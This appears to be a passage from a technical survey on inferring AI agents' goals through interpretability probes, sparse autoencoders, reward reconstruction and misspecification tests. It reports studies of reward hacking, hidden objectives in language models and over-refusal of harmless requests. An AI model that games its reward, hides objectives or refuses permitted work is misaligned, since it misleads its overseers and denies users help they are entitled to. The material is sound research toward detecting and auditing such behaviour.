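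These results only partly support the natural abstraction hypothesis. Two networks can both represent a ripe tomato as more like an apple than a brick, yet place the boundary of "food" differently. An investigator also needs to know how much reward changes from one item to the next, and the networks' representations matched least on distances. The photographs and text that such networks learn from were also made by people, which pushes the networks towards human categories in a way that doesn't apply to an agent trained from scratch in a maze.

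Even when networks agree with one another, they may not agree with people. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social life, and word associations. They then compared each category's frequency for each word with results from an earlier study of people.

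The best model's correlation with people was only 0.37, while the expected correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. Larger models did no better. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people. A second experiment with different words and categories gave similar results (0.33 for the best model and 0.91 between people).

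The gap was much smaller when the researchers asked directly how strongly each of 751 nouns related to 14 properties, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people, and larger models did better. Language models can therefore make many human distinctions when asked to, but they don't rely on them in the same way when they answer freely. This difference in use matters more to an investigator than the ability itself, because a goal depends on the concepts that affect what the agent does, and a model may represent "justice" well without acting on it.

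## Taking the vocabulary from the agent's internal representations

An investigator with access to an agent's network can look for candidate features there instead of listing them all in advance. The network computes thousands of numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an action, and any concept that affects the agent's choice must affect some of them. The hard part is working out which patterns of activation correspond to concepts, and which of those concepts the agent pursues.

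### Testing a suspected concept

The simplest method starts with a guess about what the agent represents. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. They guessed that, for each square, the agent keeps track of the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each value is either one of the four directions or "never".

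A linear probe tests such a guess. In each layer, the network has a list g of 32 activations for every square. The probe has a list of weights wₖ for each value k, computes the scores wₖ·g, and predicts the value with the highest score. Bush and colleagues fitted the weights to 3,000 recorded episodes, using what the agent later did as the right answers. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, which matters because a probe could in principle learn to predict the moves by itself, even if the network had not computed them.

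A network may also contain information that it never uses. To check whether the agent uses the information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

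| Layer edited | Agent's own path, probe weights | Agent's own path, random weights | Box's path, probe weights | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent therefore uses these representations to choose its route. But they describe only its plan, and an investigator wants to know why the agent prefers that plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly reverse-engineers a Sokoban network and finds that it extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goal. The squares where the backward search begins would be natural candidates for what an unfamiliar agent is trying to reach.

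Knowing how an agent plans can also prevent a wrong inference. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network sometimes paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time to compute. An investigator who saw only the moves might add a reward for walking in circles.

The timing of a probe also affects what it finds. The 2026 paper *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, as it navigated a grid. It found that the model's activations contained information about the surroundings and longer-term plans before the model reasoned about its move, but mostly about the next action afterwards.

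### Cheese in the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. Mini and colleagues tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

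Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the square where the paths split, which mattered even after controlling for walking distance. If the agent were maximizing a discounted reward for reaching the cheese, only walking distance should matter. A hypothesis space with fixed rewards for "cheese" and "corner" therefore misses something about this agent, perhaps that seeing cheese nearby triggers it to pursue the cheese.

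The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 that tracked the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze and checked whether the mouse's most likely action changed where the paths split. It changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

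Raising a single activation in one channel often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, the researchers averaged the probability of each step along the direct path to a chosen square. Across 13 × 13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

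### Finding features without naming them first

Probes and hand-picked channels can only confirm a concept that somebody has already thought of, while a sparse autoencoder searches for features without a predefined list of concepts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* explains that a sparse autoencoder is needed because a robot's network represents far more quantities than a layer has activations. Each activation therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and one quantity, such as the gripper's action, spreads over several activations.

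In the autoencoder described in this 2026 paper, an encoder turns a list of d activations into a longer list of m numbers, almost all of them zero. A decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up m fixed directions, each multiplied by its number. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many directions at once. Giving each recurring quantity its own direction often results in the lowest penalty. The investigator gets a dictionary of directions and a record of when each one is active, but still has to work out what the directions mean.

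A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the network itself uses the directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one part kept its random starting values. The partly random versions were only 3–8% worse when a probe used the five most helpful features to detect a concept. Another version, whose decoder could move only slightly from its random start, preserved the model's predictions about as well as a fully trained one.

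Interventions are a stricter test, but they also need controls, because an edit can make a robot fail simply by damaging its policy in general. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) switched off selected features while a robot policy was performing tasks, then compared the drop in success with the drop from switching off random features. The researchers interpreted some of their results as broad sensitivity to edits, with no sign that the chosen features mattered for particular events.

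People can learn at least some concepts that an agent discovered by itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They showed positions illustrating these concepts to four top grandmasters, all of whom got better at solving such positions. The sample is small, but the result shows that a concept missing from the investigator's vocabulary can still be learnable, a question that the new words proposed by Hewitt and colleagues left open.

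AlphaZero's training rewarded only the result of the game. Its concepts presumably help it win, so they belong in an account of how it estimates the value of a position, not in its reward function.

### What a recurrent network remembers

A recurrent network updates a memory vector after each observation. An investigator can turn this memory into a finite automaton and use the automaton's nodes as candidate nodes for a reward machine. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) introduced a method for building the automaton, called quantized bottleneck insertion.

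The method first trains two autoencoders on recordings of the agent, one for its memory vectors and one for its observations. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) explains that each autoencoder has a narrow middle layer whose units can output only −1, 0 or 1. Inserting the autoencoders into the agent's network converts every memory vector and observation into one of finitely many codes. Further training can make the altered network imitate the original more closely. The investigator then tabulates which memory code follows each pair of memory code and observation code. The result is a Moore machine, an automaton that outputs an action in each state.

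For the corridor with the key, two nodes would be enough:

| Current node | Observation | Next node | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty | A | left |
| A | key | B | right |
| B | empty | B | right |

Seeing "empty" leads to A or B depending on the current node, so the agent must remember something. The number of nodes alone would not show this, because even an agent with no memory needs a node for each action it uses. Koul and colleagues found that three memory states and 10 observations were enough to play the video game Pong perfectly. Three states can output at most three different actions, so this machine may remember very little.

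The table would look the same if the left cell held a sign about food instead of a key. If the sign sometimes indicated no food, the investigator could run the agent with that sign and look for a third node from which the agent does not go to the door. Extraction can therefore suggest which memories to test, but it does not show what the nodes mean, and the outputs are actions, not rewards.

Extraction can also lose information. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that shrinking the automaton can merge states with different meanings, and that an agent may act like the extracted automaton without working that way internally. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that builds an automaton to match the network's decisions as closely as possible on sampled training runs. The automaton would omit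 any memory that the agent doesn't use in those runs.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no memory vector of this kind. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) treats them as black boxes. Its method feeds chosen sequences to the transformer, records the outputs in a table and builds a machine that matches the table. If the machine and the transformer give different outputs for a sequence, the method uses that sequence to build a new machine.

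### Reconstructing a language model's reward

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine a sparse autoencoder with reward inference. They look for a reward that explains how a language model changed during reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores the language model's responses. They use only responses from the language model before and after this training.

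They assume that training multiplied the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose training doubled the probability of response A and halved that of response B. With the scale parameter set to 1, A's reward must exceed B's by ln 4, or about 1.39. To learn such differences, a reward network receives one response from the trained model and four from the earlier version, and must identify the trained model's. If it received only A and B, it should give A an 80% probability of being the trained model's.

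Beigi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model, with five known reward models. They also trained a new model on each reconstructed reward and asked GPT-4 to compare its responses with those of the model they were studying.

| Check | Range across the five reward models |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the true reward | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Agreement on which of two responses is better | 83.8% to 87.8% |
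| Overlap between the top-scoring 10% of responses | 88.9% to 93.2% |
| Share of comparisons won by the new model | 45.8% to 49.2% |

The highest of these correlations is 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives it as the lowest. The results are still good, since a share of 50% in the last row would mean the judge had no preference between the two models.

The fit alone would be weak evidence, because almost any change in a model's behaviour defines a reward of this form, much as any deterministic policy has a Markov reward that explains it. The match with a known reward is stronger evidence, but an investigator auditing a real model may not have a known reward to compare against. The method also explains only the change in behaviour. If both versions of the model favoured flattering answers equally, the reconstructed reward would give flattery no weight.

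The next step is to divide the reward into features. The reward network's output is a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these activations as a sum of features, so the reward can be split into one contribution per feature. Beigi and colleagues collected responses that got high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They flagged features that raised the reward of these responses and whose average contribution was more than two standard deviations above normal. They then used GPT-4o to name the flagged features from text that strongly activated them. For a model that had learned to write long answers, 22 features fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padding with lists.

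Retraining with a penalty on the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

But the sparse autoencoder's features come from the reward network, which Beigi and colleagues trained themselves, so the features may not be concepts inside the language model. Penalising them during retraining changes the model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the original model represented them. The method also needs about 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against problems nobody has anticipated.

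*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses separate probes on a language model's internal representations to measure the model's assessment of whether a program is correct, its prediction of whether the program will earn reward, and its reasoning about exploits. The study applies these probes throughout training to a fixed set of programs, including some that pass the test used for the reward but only partly satisfy a stricter one. The probes can therefore track "correct" and "rewarded" as separate concepts, which is useful because each is a candidate for the model's objective.

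Recent work on game and robot agents mostly uses sparse features to explain actions or failures, without fitting a reward to them.

### Names that bring back the old vocabulary

An autoencoder can find features without a list of concepts, but people usually still describe those features in familiar terms. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates a game-playing agent's features against human-defined concepts, such as the shape the agent selected. One score is the share of a feature's active moments at which the concept applies. A feature that corresponds to something outside the list would score badly, although it might represent the concept the investigator was missing.

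Familiar names can also hide a mismatch between the investigator's concept and the agent's. In *Interpretability in Action* (2024), researchers made a brown villager stand still under some leaves in the game Minecraft, and an agent called VPT attacked the villager as if it were a tree. An investigator who found a feature active near trees would probably have called it "tree", and would not have expected it to apply to a villager.

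Tools that translate activations into words have a similar limitation. Anthropic's Jacobian lens identifies the concepts that a language model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. But the lens outputs words or parts of words, so it can only approximate a concept that has no word.

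An investigator can avoid some of these problems by using the feature's activation directly in the candidate rewards and treating its name as a guess. The reward's predictions then don't depend on what the feature is called.

### What an intervention must show

A network can represent a goal without having it. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a transformer to predict records of goal-directed behaviour that did not include the goals. Linear probes on its activations identified the current subgoal with about 50% accuracy from the middle layers onwards. These subgoals belonged to whoever produced the behaviour, and the transformer needed to represent them only to predict what would happen next.

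Before counting a feature as part of an agent's objective, an investigator should check that the feature guides the agent's behavior. Suppose we edit the office robot's network so that it represents a reachable socket in a different room. If reaching sockets is part of the robot's objective, it should go to that room, and it should find another route if we block the first. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect, and the robot should still drive normally.

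A robot that passes this test might still value sockets only as a way to charge its battery. To check, we could let it learn that the sockets have no power, or make its network represent the battery as full. If it still seeks out sockets, they are probably part of its objective, though it could also be following a habit learned in training. The cheese is an easier case because reaching it ended the episode, so the mouse could not have wanted it for some later purpose.

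The edit may also change what the robot believes instead of what it values. The robot's attraction to a room depends on how much it values a socket and how likely it thinks the room is to have one. Halving either has the same effect on the expected value of going. Mini and colleagues faced this problem when they subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. The mouse sought the cheese less, but it often behaved as if it could not see any. Adding the vector did not make it seek cheese more.

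Finding no effect after deleting a representation is also weak evidence that the agent doesn't care about what it represents. Suppose the robot's network has two copies of "socket here" and uses whichever is stronger. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that sockets don't matter to the robot. The maze network may have this kind of redundancy, since it has 11 known cheese channels and others still unidentified.

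Finally, a reward that includes the feature and is fitted to the agent's ordinary behaviour should predict what the agent does after the edits and in new environments better than a reward without the feature.

### Working without a full explanation

These tests would be easier to design if researchers could explain everything a network computes. Anthropic's interpretability team long treated that as its main goal, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers increasingly need interpretability to investigate why current models misbehave. Another is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from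 ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains.

The company Goodfire is more optimistic, arguing that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire's evidence includes the finding that most neurons have only one identifiable role. The post's main reservation is that the difficulty of interpretation depends on the dataset. A neuron that has one role in the texts researchers examined may have another in unusual situations, where an investigator most needs to know the agent's goal.

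Researchers can uncover a language model's hidden objective without a sparse autoencoder. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* describes an experiment in which teams searched for such an objective. The team with only ordinary access to the model failed. Another team, which had the training data but no sparse autoencoder, succeeded by starting the model's response with text that suggested the model had something to hide. In a later comparison of eight techniques, analysing the training data and analysing sparse features worked best, while keyword searches helped only if the researchers already knew what to look for.

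## Detecting that no hypothesis in the space fits

A posterior distribution ranks the rewards in the hypothesis space, but it cannot show whether any of them is right. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reward R as

P(R | data) = P(data | R) × P(R) / P(data),

where P(data) is the average of P(data | R) over the space, weighted by the prior. If every reward in the space made the data a thousand times less probable, P(data) would fall by the same factor and the posterior would stay exactly the same. The division removes the one number that measures how well the space as a whole explains the agent.

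Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that even a robot that tracks its uncertainty while learning from people estimates only which hypothesis is correct, not whether any of them is. To detect a missing objective, an investigator has to compare the hypotheses' predictions with something outside the posterior, such as random behaviour or the agent's future choices.

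### Situational confidence

Researchers usually fix β, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann model. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) infer β together with θ, the weights on the features, and call β the robot's "situational confidence". If the space contains the right objective, some θ should explain the behaviour with a high β. If it doesn't, the behaviour will look close to random under every θ, so the inferred β will be low.

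Doubling every weight in θ and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so β values can be compared only if every θ has the same length. Bobu and colleagues set that length to 1.

The agent that always goes to the cross shows when this test works. Suppose the investigator records only colour, so θ is either 1 (the agent likes red) or −1 (it dislikes red), and the probability of picking the red object is 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)). The β that best fits 100 choices depends on how often the cross happened to be red.

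| Mazes with a red cross | Best θ | Best β |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 and −1 fit equally well | 0 |
| 70 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | No upper limit |

The true objective is missing from the hypothesis space in every row, but only the first two rows show much evidence of this. At β = 0, both values of θ make the same predictions, so the posterior over θ equals the prior.

### The robot-arm studies

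Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's space had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. The researchers considered 19 versions of θ and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. A trajectory's probability depends on how it compares with every other trajectory the arm could take. This cannot be computed exactly, so they compared it with 1,500 trajectories, each optimised for a random θ. They acknowledge that this sampling method has no theoretical justification, but report that it works well in practice.

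When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the posterior was almost flat across the weights θ and concentrated on the lowest values of β. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered β further.

A different starting position changed this result. Some people who were avoiding their own bodies now also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop mattered. Others took a path close to the laptop, and their demonstrations produced low confidence. With all 12 together, confidence stayed low, although avoiding the laptop ranked slightly ahead of the other hypotheses.

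The test can also raise a false alarm. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it at every point on the path, so the ideal movement was to drop straight to the table and slide along just above it, but people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration fitted poorly even though the feature was in the hypothesis space, but the robot identified the feature from all 12 together.

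In other experiments, people corrected the arm by pushing it while it moved. The robot had to respond immediately, so the researchers estimated β from the effort in the push:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in the push, and λ is the weight on effort. If someone twists the arm to level the cup, the cup may also move slightly towards the table. A much smaller push would have moved it that far, so β is low and the robot learns little from the correction. In the 2018 experiment, which also had 12 participants, Bobu and colleagues found that β was significantly higher when people corrected a feature the robot knew about (p = 0.0017).

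Another 12 people then taught the robot four tasks, with a fixed β and with an estimated one. When the relevant feature was missing, estimating β left the robot significantly closer to the intended behaviour (p = 0.001), because low confidence kept it from learning the wrong thing. When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing or understanding the tasks.

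Bobu and colleagues consider rich hypothesis spaces perhaps the method's biggest limitation. The more rewards a space contains, the more likely it is that a wrong one explains the behaviour so well that the remaining mismatch looks like slight noise. They propose using more varied data, because different wrong rewards may explain different demonstrations, but eventually no single wrong reward will explain them all.

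*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. People who care about a feature tend to keep it at a similar value in every demonstration, so if a feature varies widely, they either ignored it on purpose or failed to attend to it. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, because when a feature's β is near zero, every weight on it fits equally well. The robot therefore names the feature and asks for new demonstrations.

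This method considers only features on a list supplied in advance, but an investigator could apply the same idea to unlisted quantities in an agent's log. If the office robot always waits close to a power socket, and no candidate reward predicts this, the missing feature may well be distance to a socket.

### Testing whether history matters

A simple count can show that an agent's choices depend on its past. Over 10 episodes in the corridor, the key-fetching agent goes left from the middle cell all 10 times before it has the key and right all 10 times afterwards.

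If the agent's choice depended only on its position, the 20 choices would be independent, with the same probability of going left each time. Given 10 lefts and 10 rights, every arrangement would be equally likely. Only one of the 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 arrangements puts all the lefts before the key, so the chance of this result would be 1 in 184,756. This calculation is Fisher's exact test.

The calculation doesn't involve a reward, β or a model of planning. It counts against every position-only reward at once, as long as an agent with such a reward would act the same way whenever it was in the same position. Even with three episodes, this pattern would arise by chance only 1 time in 20. Weaker effects need more data. If the agent went left 7 times in 10 before the key and 3 times in 10 after it, a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 9% of the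 time.

The investigator still has to guess which past event matters. Splitting the choices by whether the episode's number is odd or even, for example, would put five lefts and five rights in each group and show no pattern. Testing more events also makes a false alarm more likely, but the corridor's pattern would be unlikely to arise by chance even if the investigator tried 20. Each event would have a 1 in 184,756 chance of giving such a result, so the chance that at least one did would be at most about 1 in 9,200.

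With a trained agent, the investigator can also create the histories. They can run one copy of the agent through the left cell and another through the right, return both to the middle, and compare what they do next. If the copies act differently, memory affects the agent's behavior, though the agent might be remembering a fact, as with the sign about food.

### Predicting new behaviour

A more general method is the posterior predictive check, which *Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference* (2016) describes as a way to find where a model goes wrong. The investigator chooses a discrepancy, a number that summarises some aspect of the behaviour, and computes it for the real data. They then draw rewards from the posterior, simulate an agent with each, and compute the same number for the simulated behaviour. If the real value is unusual among the simulated ones, the model describes that aspect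 badly.

The result of the check depends on which discrepancy it uses. In the corridor, the best position-only reward correctly predicts the total number of left moves, but not how often the agent goes left first and then right.

It is better to check a model against held-out episodes, because checking it against the data used to fit it is too lenient. If a feature missing from the hypothesis space always appears with a listed one, the investigator also has to change the environment so that one appears without the other.

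*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, which was told to reach a goal square in a grid, by reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal. These changes made no significant difference to its performance, but would have exposed an agent that was heading for a fixed corner.

In a more revealing test, the researchers removed a locked door but left its now useless key in the grid. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. But it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. An investigator who checked only overall accuracy would have found little wrong with the hypothesis "reach the goal". The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

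### When a prediction fails

A prediction may also fail because the agent has mistaken beliefs. The same study trained a probe to decode the model's map of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. Many mistakes may therefore come from a poor map rather than a different goal. Some matches could be coincidences, though, because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid.

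Even an investigator who knows the agent's objective may be unable to predict its behaviour when its circumstances change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between treatments A and B. It has learned exactly how each one affects ordinary patients, and then has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. Several causal models of the disease fit everything the system did before, but they differ on which treatment is better for the new patients. Depending on the model, the system could expect B to be anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than A, on a scale from 0 to 1.

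Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition under which an observer can rule out an action whichever of these causal models the agent has learned. The condition is easier to meet when the changed circumstances were already common in training, so those cases make the best predictive checks. If the agent takes an action that the candidate objective rules out under every model, different beliefs about the change can't explain that action. This reasoning assumes that the agent learned the effects of its actions correctly in training and chooses optimally.

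Adding data can also help show whether the hypothesis space is at fault. If an investigator keeps adding demonstrations from varied environments and the errors in new environments stop shrinking, a shortage of data is probably not the cause. Villin and colleagues analyse a special case in which the expert's behaviour matches a reward close to the true one, and no number of demonstrations removes the error this causes.

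### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a score for how well any goal of a given kind explains a policy. For a utility function U and each achievable level of expected utility, they find the most random policy that reaches that level. In a Markov decision process, these policies form a family π_β similar to the Boltzmann model, except that β can be negative. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π is

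MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n))],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, the average E is over its actual behaviour, and n is the number of available actions. The score measures how much better the best member of the family predicts the agent than random guessing does. When the utility function is unknown, the investigator chooses some variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and takes the highest score over every utility function of those variables.

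In one example, a mouse that steps towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and a mouse that always steps towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always steps away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

The cross-seeking agent in the original 100 mazes scores 0.08 per maze when the variable is the colour of the chosen object and 0.69 when it is the shape. The low score for colour shows that no utility function based on colour predicts the agent much better than guessing, but it does not show that the agent has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues likewise describe their measure as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that an agent can be goal-directed even when that evidence is lacking.

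A low score can also result from an incomplete search. The experiments used a neural network to represent the utility function, and training may not find the network that predicts best, so the computed score is only a lower bound on the true score.

A high score also does not mean that the investigator has found the right objective. The experiments used a grid with a cliff and a rewarded goal region. When the researchers enlarged this region from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best utility function over states stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares explained its behaviour better than the true reward.

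The score also depends heavily on which variables the utility function is defined over. If they include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, for the same reason that a Markov reward can explain any such policy. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to score a language model on the text it produces. Adding variables can never lower the true score, so an investigator who sees the score rise after adding one should check that the new utility function also predicts behaviour in environments not used to find it.

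Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. For instance, it is hard to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. This is a serious problem for establishing an agent's actual goal, but a less serious one for testing a hypothesis space, because fit is what that test needs to measure.

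In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) train a classifier to distinguish randomly generated policies from policies produced by optimising random rewards, rather than scoring individual utility functions. In environments with 10 states, the most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state. If a new policy resembles the random ones, rewards of the kind sampled probably don't explain it well, but the classifier can't show what kind would.

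### Other causes of a poor fit

Each test can give a warning when the objective is in the space, and can miss an objective that isn't.

| Test | Warning sign | Other possible causes | When it misses a missing objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational confidence | β is low for every θ | Random errors, a wrong model of planning, or no goal | A listed feature accompanies the missing one |
| History test | Choices in the same recorded state depend on the past | Memory of unseen facts, or learning during the episode | The objective needs no memory, or the investigator tests the wrong event |
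| Predictive check | The agent acts differently from the simulations | Lack of skill, false beliefs, or a wrong model of planning | The change leaves the two features together, or the discrepancy ignores the difference |
| MEG | The score is low for the chosen variables | Random errors, no goal, or an incomplete search | The chosen variables happen to predict the behaviour |

Random errors are the easiest cause to rule out in a trained agent, because the investigator can run it repeatedly from the same starting point. With β = 0.85, the colour-only model gives the agent less than a 0.1% chance of making the same choice 20 times in the same maze. The cross-seeking agent will make the same choice every time, so randomness in the agent can't explain what the model treats as noise.

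Lack of skill is harder to rule out. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its measured abilities. An agent scores 1 if it uses them fully and 0 if it performs no better than random, so one that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it builds the best tower its measurements allow. The method works only for a known task whose component skills the investigator can test separately.

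An investigator could also use the same algorithm to train reference agents on objectives in the space, then apply the same tests to them. If β is about 5 for the reference agents and 0.5 for the agent under investigation, ordinary training imperfections are unlikely to explain the gap.

A wrong model of planning is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is impossible in general to infer an agent's way of planning along with its reward. Inferring the reward therefore requires some assumption about planning or separate data on it.

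A wrong planning model may still fit the observed behaviour well. In Skalse and Abate's framework, the inferred reward reproduces that behaviour exactly, however wrong the reward is, so testing the fit on the same behaviour cannot reveal the error. Some assumptions about planning are easier to refute. For example, if the investigator's model produces only deterministic policies, an agent that acts differently in identical runs must be following some other rule.

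### Auditing a language model

*The Alignment Auditor* applies Bayesian IRL to language models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers trained an "expert" version to get good scores from a toxicity classifier. The evidence consists of pairs of completions of the same prompt, one from the expert and one from the original model.

The candidate reward for a completion o is a weighted sum θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a fixed list of numbers taken from the language model's representation of the text. The probability that the expert's completion is better is 1/(1 + e^(−αθ·Δφ)), where Δφ is the difference between the two completions' lists and α is a constant. This space is narrow because the reward depends only on the completion, so the answer "yes" gets the same reward whatever the question was. A weighted sum also can't represent combinations of features that φ leaves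 out.

One of the study's measures is the volume of the posterior. A shrinking posterior counts as evidence that ambiguity is falling, and a growing one as a possible sign of misspecification. But the posterior in this model can't grow, apart from errors in the computation. The method approximates it with a separate bell curve for each weight. Each new pair of completions changes the precision of weight i (one divided by its variance) as follows:

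new precision = old precision + average of α² p(1 − p)(Δφᵢ)²,

where p is the predicted probability that the expert's completion is better, and the average is over the posterior. The added term is never negative. For a given pair it is largest when p is one-half, which is when the reward can't tell the completions apart. A space with no useful features would therefore tend to shrink the posterior fastest.

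The study's comparison shows that the posterior's volume is a poor measure of fit. For Llama-3.2-1B, processing the data in five successive rounds instead of one lowered the logarithm of the volume measure from −196 to −897, an enormous contraction. Accuracy on pairs fell from 76.0% to 75.2%, while the chance of ranking a non-toxic text above a toxic one rose from 80% to 83%.

Mutual information measures how much the rewards in the posterior disagree. Suppose two rewards are equally probable. If one gives a 90% chance that a completion is better and the other gives 10%, the mutual information is 0.37 nats. If both give 50%, it is zero, and the method treats all the uncertainty as coming from the text itself. But both rewards can also give 50% because they lack a relevant feature.

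In the study, predictions about single texts remained very uncertain while mutual information was low. The researchers concluded that many texts were inherently ambiguous, but the hypothesis space may instead have lacked the features needed to judge them. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance of ranking a non-toxic text above a toxic one rose to 92%. This suggests that better features resolved some of the ambiguity, although the texts also came from a different model.

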